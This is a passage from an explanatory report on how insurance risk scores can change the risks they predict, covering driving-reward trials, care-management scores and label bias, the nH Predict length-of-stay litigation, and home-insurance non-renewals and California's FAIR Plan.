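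Prices can reduce risk more easily in driving than in health. A driver who slows down is safer on that trip, and the app records it. Many of the diseases that wellness programmes try to prevent take decades to develop, and an activity they reward, such as attending a class, is only loosely connected to avoiding a heart attack.

### Trials of driving rewards

In *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, Delgado, Ebert and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 2,020 customers of the insurer Progressive into six groups for seven weeks in 2019. Half of them had been holding their phones for more than 216 seconds per hour of driving. One group received weekly messages comparing their phone use with that of similar drivers, and another could earn up to $50 at the end, much as in a typical insurance programme. Neither measure had a significant effect alone, but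 together they cut phone use by 15%. Splitting the same money into weekly payments, and presenting each one as something the driver could lose, cut it by 21%, and doubling the money did not reduce it further.

The app let customers relabel a trip to say they had been a passenger, so a driver could have earned the reward by relabelling instead of putting the phone down. Delgado and colleagues repeated the analysis using the app's original labels, and the same three groups still showed significant reductions, but the effect had disappeared by the follow-up period, which lasted about 40 days on average.

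Ebert and colleagues then tested something closer to a full insurance programme. They recruited 1,449 drivers through social media, recorded their driving for six weeks, and randomly assigned them to one of four groups for the next twelve weeks. The control group was only recorded. Two groups worked on one habit at a time, which was assigned in one group and chosen by the drivers in the other. The remaining group got weekly scores for all four habits, as insurers usually provide. Drivers in these three groups could earn up to $100. They sped 11% to 13% less than the control group, braked hard 16% to 21% less often and accelerated sharply 16% to 25% less often. The three forms of feedback worked about equally well.

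Phone use did not change, probably because drivers worked on their low scores and their phone scores were already high. The average driver began with a phone score of 93 out of 100, despite holding the phone for 6.3% of driving time. The average speeding score was only 71, although drivers spent less time speeding (4.0%) than holding their phones. Only about a quarter said they had tried to use their phones less, even though research cited by Ebert and colleagues found that handheld use multiplies the odds of a crash by between 2 and 12. An insurer that scores a habit too generously can lead customers to work on other habits instead.

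Money may have mattered less than the scores. On average, drivers in the three reward groups earned only $2.67 more than the control group's driving would have earned. But scores alone had not been enough in the Progressive trial, so people may need some reward to start paying attention, even if its size matters little.

The improvements mostly persisted for six weeks after the rewards stopped, though some differences were no longer statistically significant. This seems to conflict with Jin and Vasserman's finding that claims rose after monitoring ended, and with *Information, assessment, or decision*, a driving simulator study in which, according to its discussion, safety gains usually fade when rewards end. One difference is that Ebert and colleagues' app kept recording during the follow-up, whereas Jin and Vasserman's drivers had unplugged the device. Six weeks is also a short time, and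 nobody knows whether the app's users would have kept their new habits if it had stopped recording.

The trial was also too small to show whether the changes prevented crashes. In the exit survey, 17, 17 and 20 people in the three reward groups reported a crash during the previous 18 weeks, compared with 18 in the control group. Penn Medicine reported Ebert's estimate that universal enrolment could prevent 300,000 crashes a year, but that estimate is extrapolated from driving habits and assumes that drivers who now decline these programmes would respond as well as the volunteers did.

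### Simulated drivers

Some recent papers report larger gains from smarter pricing, but their drivers exist only in a computer. In He and Mintz (2026), *Prescriptive Optimization for Adaptive Auto-insurance Pricing with Telematics Data*, an insurer adjusts each driver's discount every year according to how they responded to earlier ones. The simulation uses this rule:

next year's chance of a claim = baseline + θ × (this year's chance − baseline) − β × discount × this year's chance

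Here β is the driver's sensitivity to discounts, and θ is the share of any improvement that carries over to the next year. For a driver with a 5% baseline chance of a claim, a β of 1 and a θ of one half, a 10% discount lowers that chance to 4.5% in the first year and eventually to about 4.2%. If the discount stops, half of the remaining improvement disappears each year.

He and Mintz applied this rule to synthetic records modelled on a Canadian insurer's programme, drawing each driver's β and θ at random. The combined yearly cost of claims and discounts fell from $12.44 million to an average of $9.48 million, or to $8.57 million when they assumed that drivers were more sensitive. β plays the same role as the feedback strength e did for the invented driver, except that the simulation excludes discounts that have no effect or cause harm. The paper offers a method for dividing a limited discount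 budget among many drivers, but the savings result from its assumptions about how drivers respond.

*From Explaining to Enabling* (2026), which also relies on predictions, describes a method for telling policyholders which changes would lower their predicted claims. It uses synthetic data modelled on a Canadian programme. One driver is advised to move their trips to the morning rush hour and eliminate extreme braking and acceleration, which would bring their predicted claim frequency to 7%, with an upper bound of 18%. But if morning commuters make fewer claims only because they are more careful people, switching to the morning rush hour will lower a reckless driver's predicted claims without doing much to reduce their actual risk.

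### When a price can change a risk

A price can reduce a risk only if the insured person can do something about that risk. *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) reports that customers of a usage-based programme braked hard less often but did not drive fewer miles. Most people can brake more gently, but few can shorten their journey to work. Habit also limits control. In the Progressive trial, the quarter of drivers who used their phones most did not improve. *Incentive-Based Telematics and Driver Safety*, a study of everyday driving during reward challenges, reports that average drivers sped less often and by less, while high-risk drivers improved only partly. In both studies, the drivers with the most room to improve, whom an insurer would most like to change, responded least.

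People also have to notice the price when they are deciding what to do. In *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention*, Jin (2023) found that drivers' phone use was dangerous but did not respond to changes in their insurance cover, or to weather that made it more dangerous. A single text-message warning had a lasting effect. The programme Jin and Vasserman studied may have worked partly because its device could beep when a driver did something that counted against them, even though customers did not know the exact pricing formula.

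Drivers also have to be able to afford to respond. Ebert and colleagues found no significant difference in response between richer and poorer households, but gentle braking costs nothing. New tyres or a car with automatic emergency braking are expensive, and a surcharge leaves less money for them. A night-shift worker would need a different job to stop driving at night.

Many of the factors in a premium are largely outside people's control, so charging more does little to change them. A higher premium can't change a person's age or genes. US car insurers usually consider the population density of a driver's neighbourhood, but hardly anyone would move house to save on car insurance. A higher price can still change whether people drive or buy cover at all.

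A high premium could worsen a driver's score without affecting their driving, because US car insurers commonly take credit records into account, including missed payments and bankruptcies. A driver who misses a bill because of a high premium could therefore pay more at the next renewal, which could cause them to miss another bill.

None of the trials tested this kind of harm, because they all offered rewards and never charged anyone more. The insurer Jin and Vasserman studied rarely imposed surcharges, and monitored drivers who got a surcharge or no discount were more likely than others to leave when their renewal price rose.

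## Interventions triggered by a score

A surcharge leaves customers to work out what to change, but an insurer can also intervene directly by sending a nurse or a plumber, enrolling a patient in a care programme, or stopping payment for a treatment. US health insurers widely use scores this way, since the law mostly stops them from charging sick people more. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, which collects responses from health organisations, one payer wrote that it used algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business", including care programmes, actuarial work and keeping members.

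### How the action changes the record

Suppose a home insurer's model flags 1,000 houses and gives each a 4% chance of a water claim in the coming year. The insurer sends a plumber to all of them, and the visits prevent three in four of the expected claims, so ten homeowners make a claim instead of 40. An actuary who compares the scores with the claims will conclude that the model overstated the risk fourfold, although the scores correctly estimated the risk without a plumber's visit.

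As with the Austin roof, the insurer cannot tell from the claims whether the danger was ever real. There would also have been ten claims if the true risk was 1% and the visits did nothing. Refitting the model to those claims would cut the flagged houses' scores to about 1%, perhaps below the cut-off for a visit. If the visits had been working and then stopped, 40 of those houses would leak the following year.

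The insurer could test whether the plumber's visits prevent leaks by withholding them from 500 of the houses, chosen at random. If the visits work, about 20 claims will come from the unvisited half and about five from the visited half. In that case, the test will have allowed about 15 leaks that a plumber would have prevented.

Withholding help makes a model's predictions look more accurate. Ten patients recovering in a nursing facility after a hospital stay might need 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 20, 23 and 25 days there, an average of 17. A model that cannot distinguish between the patients predicts 17 days for each. If everyone stays as long as they need, the predictions are off by an average of 3.6 days.

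Suppose the insurer stops paying after day 17 and no patient can afford to stay longer. Four patients leave early, the average error falls to 1.8 days, and the model appears twice as accurate. The recorded stays now average 15.2 days, so a model refitted to them predicts 15.2. If the insurer makes each new prediction the limit, the average falls to 14.2 days, then 13.6, and continues towards 10 days, the shortest stay in the group. This can happen without anyone at the insurer intending it. If a patient goes home too soon and falls, a hospital will record the fall, but the prediction of that patient's length of stay will still be scored as accurate.

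### Patients chosen for past hospital stays

The Camden Coalition, a non-profit in Camden, New Jersey, used up-to-date hospital data to find people who were repeatedly admitted to hospital, a practice that became known as hotspotting. Its selection rule worked as a very simple risk score, under which adults qualified if they had at least two chronic conditions and two or more hospital stays in the past six months. For one to three months after a patient left hospital, a team from several professions helped arrange their care. In 2012 the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, began paying the Coalition to test and expand the model.

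*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein et al., 2020) reports a randomised trial that assigned 399 patients to the programme and 401 to usual care. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of the programme group had been readmitted, compared with 61.7% of the control group. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect, since the result was compatible with anything from a fall of about six percentage points to a rise of nearly eight.

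Admissions in the programme group fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrolment and the six months after. They fell about as much among patients who got no extra help, so without a control group the programme would have looked very effective.

A group selected for an extreme result tends to have a more ordinary result next time, because chance usually contributed to the first one. This is called regression to the mean. Suppose 900 people average 0.2 hospital stays per half-year, another 100 average one stay, and stays occur at random. In any half-year, about 16 of the healthier people and 26 of the sicker ones will have two or more stays. A programme that selects people with two or more stays would pick these 42, who average 2.3 stays in that half-year. In the next half-year, they would average 0.7 stays without any help, a drop of almost 70%.

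A care programme that compares its patients' costs before and after enrolment will therefore report large savings even if it does nothing. Such a comparison would have been misleading in Camden. Early studies of wellness programmes had a different flaw because they compared volunteers with everyone else.

The null result may have occurred because the team could not deliver otherwise sound help, or because patients needed something that a few months of coordination could not provide, such as a home. According to *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings*, a systematic review that rated the trial's quality as high, 95% of the programme group engaged with the team, but fewer than 30% got the planned home visit and doctor's appointment. Many patients had no stable housing or telephone, and doctors had few free appointments. The programme did not increase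 the use of government benefits either.

The selection rule did find people at high risk, as more than six in ten patients in the control group were back in hospital within six months. But a programme's benefit to a person is the difference between their expected loss with help and without it, and a rule based on past admissions estimates only one of the two. Suppose a nurse's help would cut one patient's risk of readmission from 60% to 58% and another's from 25% to 10%. A risk score would rank the first patient higher, though help would reduce the second patient's risk by more than seven times as much.

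*Implementation Science Workshop* describes a clinic for frequent hospital users in the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, which found patients through risk scores, past use of care and referrals from other clinicians. It reports that some patients' hospital use barely changes even with intensive help, while others may do well with something much cheaper. A clinician's referral may include information that a score lacks about whether a patient would benefit, for instance that the patient keeps returning because nobody has explained how to use an inhaler.

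The Camden result doesn't settle whether similar intensive programmes work. *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* lists several randomised trials in which similar programmes reduced costs, hospital stays or emergency visits, and others that found no such reductions. The trial protocol *Hotspotters Project* describes a further trial of 12 months of care for people who combine heavy use of acute care with physical, mental or social problems. In its stepped-wedge design, every group eventually gets the programme, starting at randomly assigned times, and groups still waiting serve as controls.

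### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

The rule in Camden counted hospital stays, but many insurers and hospital systems bought software that ranked patients by predicted spending. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The hospital used the score to decide which patients should get extra help, such as more nursing time and easier access to appointments.

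No database records health need directly, but insurers record every bill, so the developer trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year. The model did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Anyone comparing predicted with actual costs would have found nothing wrong.

Obermeyer and co-authors compared the scores with the patients' illnesses. Among patients whose scores were just high enough to qualify them automatically for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Because Black patients had poorer access to care, their bills were lower than those of equally ill White patients, so the model rated them as healthier than they were. Correcting the gap would have raised Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to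 *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*.

Researchers now call this label bias, because the label, meaning the outcome a model learns to predict, is a poor stand-in for the outcome that matters. In a performative setting, acting on the score can also hide the error. A patient whose score is too low to trigger extra help may keep seeing doctors rarely, so their bills may stay as low as the model predicted.

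Many programmes exist to find expensive patients and reduce their costs, but a score trained to predict cost serves even that purpose badly. A patient on dialysis is very expensive every year, and a nurse's call will not change that. The programme saves money on patients whose costs it can prevent, and a ranking by total cost doesn't identify them. A ranking by number of illnesses would share out help more fairly between equally sick people, but it still ranks patients by need, and the sickest aren't always the ones a given programme can help.

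*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study was limited to a single algorithm at a single medical centre. Obermeyer and co-authors later developed a corrected version that predicted risk more fairly and accurately. The study's influence extends beyond that algorithm. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* uses care-management scores as its example of label bias and asks reviewers to check whether a model's target is a suitable stand-in for patients' needs.

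Over the same years, medical societies have moved to take race out of clinical formulas. In 2023, for example, an American Thoracic Society panel decided that doctors should not take race into account when interpreting lung tests (*Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*). That reform would not have caught the problem Obermeyer and co-authors found, because the algorithm had never used race. Finding it requires comparing scores with an independent measure of health. According to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, the field still had no agreed quantitative method in 2024 for running such checks routinely on models already in use.

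### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

Scores can also prompt an insurer to limit care. The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people recovering after a hospital stay get daily nursing or therapy. Its owner, naviHealth, manages such care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024.

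The most detailed account of nH Predict comes from UnitedHealth Group, the company defending it. *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists what the tool estimates: the patient's likely gains in daily functioning, the help they will need at home, the intensity of therapy, their chance of returning to hospital, their length of stay, and where similar patients went afterwards. The company describes the tool as a planning aid that lets staff order safety equipment or arrange home care in time.

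Critics say the predicted length of stay became a limit on the actual stay. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, which alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors.

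Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry, also relays reporting by the news site STAT that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, which gave them a reason to make the predictions come true. If the target applied to each patient, a stay projected at 17 days could vary by only about four hours. If it applied to an average over many patients, individual stays could vary more, but longer stays than projected would have to be offset by shorter ones.

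*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites a document investigators obtained that seems to show the pattern in one case. naviHealth projected that a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019 would stay 16.6 days. According to the patient's lawyer, it denied further cover on day 17. A prediction based on similar patients estimates a typical stay, and many patients will need longer. But one case can't show how often naviHealth ended cover on the predicted day, and this patient's condition may have justified the decision.

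UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything. Its lawyers say that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. They say any refusal comes from one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. Coordinators do use it to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs the facility, although the company says they set the schedule by their own clinical judgment.

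Even if everything in the company's account is true, the prediction can affect when a patient's cover ends. A physician can end cover only when a coordinator refers the case, and the predicted stay influences when a coordinator looks at it. Reviewing a patient around the predicted discharge date is sensible planning, but it means the prediction helps determine when the insurer considers whether to stop paying. A patient who is slightly too well to meet the criteria on that day may go home, whereas a review a week earlier or later might have gone differently.

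### What the denial figures can show

Senate staff found that UnitedHealthcare initially refused 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, which they describe as the first full year that naviHealth managed this care for the insurer. They found no sign that patients' needs had changed enough to explain the increase. These figures cover admission requests, not lengths of stay. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions and that a company presentation suggesting otherwise was mistaken. Senate staff did not attribute the denials to an algorithm.

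High denial rates also occur where the tool is not used. UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for long-term acute care hospitals or inpatient rehabilitation facilities. Yet the federal health department's inspector general found in *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* that the three largest insurers denied requests for both types of facility at higher rates than most of their competitors in June 2024.

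The "90% error rate" attributed to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit. It is the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a later reviewer reversed. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appealed, which would be two appeals in 1,000 denials. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the reversal rate is weak evidence about the other 998.

Better figures exist for admissions. The inspector general reviewed 19 companies that cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, and PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) summarises the results. The companies refused 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the companies reversed 95% of those. So at least 17% of all the refusals were wrong by the insurers' own later judgment.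 The true share could be far higher, but nobody reviewed the refusals that weren't appealed.

The public lacks even these numbers for length of stay. In a 2026 letter to Humana, another large insurer that has used naviHealth, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked how long patients had been in a facility, on average, when Humana told them that cover was ending, and how often patients appealed. The letter appears in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, published by Blumenthal's office. Comparing such records with each patient's predicted stay could show whether notices cluster around the predicted day.

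The Senate documents also describe what insurers wanted scores to predict. CVS, the third of the large Medicare Advantage insurers, developed a programme that concentrated on requests with "a significant probability to be denied". When it tested a model built to approve as many requests as possible, it found that the model threatened profits by approving cases the company thought it should refuse. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group met to discuss using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. Its stated aim was to get decisions right earlier. Such a score could help an insurer correct wrong denials before patients appeal, but it could equally help the insurer identify patients who will not appeal.

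UnitedHealth lists a patient's likely gains in functioning during the stay among nH Predict's estimates, but not how the patient would do without the stay. Another week in a facility is worth paying for if the patient would recover better with it than without it, whereas the length-of-stay estimate describes how long comparable people stayed. A frail patient may stop improving before a long predicted stay ends, and another may be a few therapy sessions away from walking safely when the predicted day has passed.

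### The lawsuits in late 2026

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the Minnesota plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. UnitedHealth could therefore win even if some patients went home too early.

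The plaintiffs have since won access to much of the evidence. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to 2017 on how naviHealth developed and used the tool, the savings it expected on post-acute care, and how it assessed the staff who recommended care. She deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. She also refused the plaintiffs the tool's data, rules and source code, so the documents may not show whether the model was trained on stays that the insurer had cut short.

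In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs also say that members overpaid for their plans, because they bought cover with decisions by clinicians and got something worth less. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would amount to revising a price filed with a regulator. On 1 September 2026 Elkins allowed the company to amend its answer, gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, and asked both sides to propose new dates for the rest of the schedule. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had set the previous timetable in May, in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). Under that order, the plaintiffs had until 31 December to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members, and the case was to be ready for trial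 around 6 December 2027.

Humana faces a similar suit in Kentucky. In August 2025 Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings let claims of fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of contract proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). In the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a planning document the two sides filed the next month, Humana called the allegations "categorically false" and said that its physicians make every decision to deny such care. The plaintiffs had not yet asked for class status in July 2026, when the court considered a joint request to change the timetable.

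## When the score decides who stays insured

The patients in the nH Predict dispute remained insured even when the insurer stopped paying for a particular stay. A risk score can also leave a person uninsured. The person may then be worse off in ways that make the prediction come true, and the insurer no longer sees what happens to them.

### How people lose cover

An insurer can reject an applicant, decline to renew an existing policy, or offer to renew at a price the customer can't or won't pay, so that the policy lapses. The same score can lead to any of these. If an owner's roof scores badly, one company might reject the owner and another might offer to renew for $9,000, and the owner might end up uninsured either way. In the insurer's records, an owner who lets the $9,000 policy lapse looks like a customer who chose to leave.

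Some of these departures show up in the returns that home insurers file with US state regulators. *Examining Homeowner Property Insurance Market Dynamics* (Czajkowski and Harms, 2026) uses these returns to report that insurers declined to renew about 2.02 million home policies in 2024 and cancelled 5.82 million because the customer had not paid. The second figure includes people who moved to another company, and the returns don't show how many of the others stopped paying because their premium had gone up. The paper doesn't count rejected applications, so the public knows least about the people who never got cover.

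### What losing cover does to health

Health insurance pays for care that can stop an illness getting worse, so refusing someone cover can help bring about the illness the insurer feared. Comparing insured people with uninsured people would not show how strong this effect is, because uninsured Americans tend to be poorer and in worse health to begin with. Economists have instead looked for cases where something unrelated to health decided who had cover.

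Budgeting and design led the US tax authority to run an accidental experiment when it wrote to people who had paid a tax penalty for being uninsured. *Health Insurance and Mortality* (Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin, 2021) compared the 3.9 million households that received a letter with a randomly chosen group that did not. More of the people who got letters had insurance over the next two years, and among previously uninsured people aged 45 to 64, there was about one fewer death for every 1,648 people sent a letter. Because the letters were assigned at random, the difference in deaths is hard to explain by anything other than the letters. But a letter persuades only a few of its readers to buy insurance, so the study gives only a rough idea of how much insurance helps each person who gains it.

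Wyse and Meyer (2023), in *Saved by Medicaid*, studied a much larger change, in which US states expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. They linked the 2010 census to tax records for 37 million low-income adults and compared deaths across states that expanded the programme at different times or not at all. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which is rare for a study of this kind and prevented them from choosing the method that gave the most striking result. Expansion raised enrolment by 12 percentage points and cut deaths among all low-income adults by 2.5%. If the whole reduction came from the extra 12% who enrolled, their risk of death fell by 2.5 ÷ 0.12, or about 21%.

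Younger adults accounted for nearly half of the years of life saved, because each of them had longer left to live. UChicago News reports that Medicaid expansion saved about 27,400 lives between 2010 and 2022, and that another 12,800 deaths could have been avoided if every state had expanded. The states that expanded were not chosen at random, so the estimate assumes that death rates in expansion and non-expansion states would otherwise have moved in parallel.

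Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer studied Medicare's drug benefit in years when it covered prescriptions up to a yearly limit, after which patients paid the full price themselves. People join in the month they turn 65, and the limit was the same whenever they joined. With a limit of $2,500, someone who joined in February had about $227 of coverage a month through December, while someone who joined in September had $625. Birth month has little to do with health, so the monthly amount each person had was close to random.

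Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer (2024), in *The Health Costs of Cost Sharing*, found that each $100 cut in the monthly budget raised the chance of dying by 0.0164 percentage points a month, or 13.9%. Among 100,000 people, that is about 16 extra deaths a month on top of the usual 118. In the 2021 working-paper version, they also used machine learning to identify the patients most likely to have a heart attack or another event that drugs can prevent. These patients cut back more than low-risk patients on the drugs that would have helped them most, such as statins. Only a third of the 65-year-olds they surveyed believed that missing their drugs for up to a month could have serious consequences.

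A score that sorts people by their risk of illness may therefore single out those whom losing cover would harm most. Take a person with a 1% chance of dying this year without insurance. If Wyse and Meyer's estimate applied to them, cover would lower that to about 0.8%. A model trained on uninsured people predicts 1%, the insurer refuses cover because of this prediction, and the person's risk stays at 1%. The prediction is accurate only because the refusal left the person uninsured. The insurer needed the risk the person would have had with cover, about 0.8%.

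No score excluded anybody in these studies, and US law now stops most health insurers from refusing people for being ill. The studies measure the harm, in deaths, that exclusion would do if a score caused it, while insurers mostly predict spending. Someone without cover may die sooner and still have smaller medical bills, because they see doctors less often. If they later qualify for Medicare, the government pays to treat whatever was neglected.

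### Why life and home insurance are different

A life insurer pays after the death, so rejecting an applicant doesn't make them more likely to die. The family may lose the house, or a daughter may leave university, but the underwriter's decision doesn't affect whether the prediction of death is right. The effect Wyse and Meyer measured has no obvious counterpart in life insurance.

Home insurance also pays for a loss after it has happened, and a house with no policy is about as likely to burn as the same house with one. Losing coverage can still affect the risk of damage indirectly, in either direction. Insurers can press owners to trim their trees, as Travelers did in Austin, but not after dropping them. An uninsured owner who can't pay to repair a small hole in the roof may end up with a flooded bedroom. But an uninsured owner who knows that a fire would ruin them might clear brush more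 carefully than an insured neighbour. Nobody has measured the overall result with study designs like those used for health insurance, and there is no reason to expect an effect as large as 21%.

If a house burns down after an insurer has refused to cover it, the family may be left with a mortgage on an empty lot, when insurance would have let them rebuild. The insurer's score does not predict what happens to the family after a fire, so even a perfectly accurate score would not capture most of the damage a refusal does.

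### Errors that retraining cannot correct

If an insurer wrongly thinks a type of house is safe, the mistake usually shows up in claims and the next model corrects it. But the insurer doesn't get that correction when it refuses to cover a type of house it wrongly thinks is dangerous.

Suppose an insurer estimates the yearly chance of a claim for each type of house by dividing past claims by years of cover, and refuses to insure any type with an estimate above 12%. It has only 20 years of cover on record for flat-roofed houses and 20 for timber houses. The true chance of a claim is 5% for flat-roofed houses, but there happened to be three claims, while the true chance for timber houses is 14%, but there was only one. There are 100 houses of each type in the market, and every year the insurer adds the new claims to its records and estimates again.

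| | Flat-roofed houses | Timber houses |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of a claim | 5% | 14% |
| Starting record | 3 claims in 20 years of cover | 1 claim in 20 years of cover |
| Starting score | 15% | 5% |
| Year 1 | Refused | 100 covered, 14 claims |
| Score after year 1 | 15% | 12.5% (15 claims in 120 years) |
| Year 2 onwards | Refused | Refused |
| Score after ten years | 15% | 12.5% |

The underestimate lasted one year, but the overestimate will last as long as the insurer keeps its records, because the insurer turns away flat-roofed houses and so collects no new data on them. Such errors are fairly common in small samples. Twenty houses with a true risk of 5% will produce three or more claims about 7.5% of the time, so if the insurer began with 20 houses from each of 100 equally safe types, it would wrongly turn away seven or eight types.

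The final model is performatively stable. It would also pass an accuracy check, because the insurer can only check houses it covers. An insurer that discarded records after five years would eliminate the original error, but it would then have no data on flat-roofed houses and would score them on whatever features they share with other houses.

Covering all 100 flat-roofed houses for a year would be expected to bring five claims, and the score would fall to 8 ÷ 120, or 6.7%, well under the cutoff. Unlike a refusal, a high price would also add to the record through any owners who paid it, although those owners may be the riskier ones. Competition ought to fix such mistakes, because a rival that covered flat roofs would find them profitable. It can't do so if the rivals all buy their scores from the same supplier.

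Wildfire is a partial exception, because a burnt house is visible regardless of who insured it. California's fire agency inspects buildings after major fires and records the damage, so a modeller can find out what happened to the houses an insurer refused. Nobody keeps a similar public record of burst pipes. Even with the fire records, wildfires are so rare at any one address that correcting a score takes decades of records, or data from many fires.

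California law also forces insurers to keep some customers they might have dropped. After the Dove Fire, the state barred insurers from cancelling or declining to renew 50,000 residential policies in three counties, according to Insurance Journal's *California Orders Insurance Nonrenewal Moratorium for 50,000 Following Dove Fire* (2026). Such bans last a year, so insurers also get a year of claims data on houses they might have dropped. That is very little data, because in most years hardly any of those houses would burn, and in a bad year hundreds might burn on the same afternoon.

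### Home insurance as the current test

Czajkowski and Harms report that insurers declined to renew 19.6 of every 1,000 home policies nationally in 2024, up from 10.5 in 2022. In the western states the rate more than tripled, from 8.0 to 25.1. The total number of policies barely changed, from 103.5 million to 103.3 million, and regional companies took on many of the customers that national ones dropped. Most owners who lost a policy therefore probably found another insurer, although policies on newly built homes could have offset the loss of some who did not.

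Insurers declined to renew 4.45% of policies in Utah in 2025, the highest rate of any state and more than 2.6 times Utah's rate a year earlier. California had the second-highest rate, 2.93%, which was slightly below its 2024 rate of 3.18% but 3.6 times its 2018 rate. Weiss Ratings, a firm that grades insurers' finances, published these figures in *Utah Homeowners Dropped by Insurers at Highest Rate in Nation* (2026).

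It is unknown how many of these decisions came from a wildfire model or an aerial photograph, because the returns count non-renewals without giving the reasons. An insurer might drop a house because of its score, because the owner has made three claims, or because the insurer already covers too many houses on the same hillside. Regulators began collecting more detailed data by ZIP code in March 2026, including premiums, losses and non-renewals, but Czajkowski and Harms do not list risk scores or reasons among the data collected.

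Andrew Engler, the chief executive of RockRose Risk, thinks models are often at fault when insurers drop clients over wildfire risk (Rosanes 2026, *Wildfire nonrenewals are a model problem, not a property problem*). He advises brokers on getting those clients back into the private market, so he has a business reason to think other insurers misjudge them. Some independent evidence suggests that insurers are also pulling back from less dangerous places. United Policyholders' *California's FAIR Plan carries growing load as insurers retreat beyond wildfire zones* reports a Bloomberg analysis of the FAIR Plan, the state's insurer of last resort for owners who can't find a policy elsewhere. About 14% of the plan's policies, and 28% of the value it insures, were in mostly urban areas with lower fire risk.

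That doesn't prove that the scores were wrong. An urban owner might have old wiring. An insurer that wants to shrink in California may drop safe houses along with dangerous ones, since it can lose money even on a safe house if the premium is too low.

### The insurer of last resort

The FAIR Plan grew by 39% in the year to September 2025 and had 668,609 policies by the end of that year, according to Araullo's *FAIR Plan growth fuels debate over California insurance reforms*. It covers half the homes in some high-risk places, including Malibu and Truckee. By June 2026 it was insuring $768 billion of property with $200 million to $400 million in cash, or at most about five cents for every $100 insured, according to KQED's *California FAIR Plan Announces 29.1% Rate Hike for Homeowners This Fall* (2026). For a large disaster, the plan relies on reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves),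 bonds, surcharges on policyholders and money it can demand from private insurers.

The charges on private insurers can cause one company's retreat to prompt others. Insurers pay roughly in proportion to their share of the California market, so a company that shrinks cuts its own future bill, while every owner it drops who then joins the plan increases the bill for those who stay. Stanford University's *Interactive Maps* (2025) raises the concern that insurers may write less business to avoid these charges. If so, an insurer that predicts trouble in California and leaves makes the state a worse place for the others to do business. Predictions in home insurance may therefore be self-fulfilling much more through their effect on the market than through their effect on the house.

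The plan covers only fire, so its customers need a second policy to cover burst pipes or theft. Other homeowners turn to surplus-lines insurers, which face looser price rules and usually have no state fund to pay claims if they fail. Californian homeowners paid these companies $1.3 billion in 2025, up from $85 million in 2018. Weiss Ratings calculates that over the past five years they paid 49 cents in claims per dollar of premium, compared with nearly 71 cents at ordinary insurers. Rosanes (2026), in *California's homeowners insurance market is now 15% nonstandard*, counts the plan and surplus lines together as 15% of the market.

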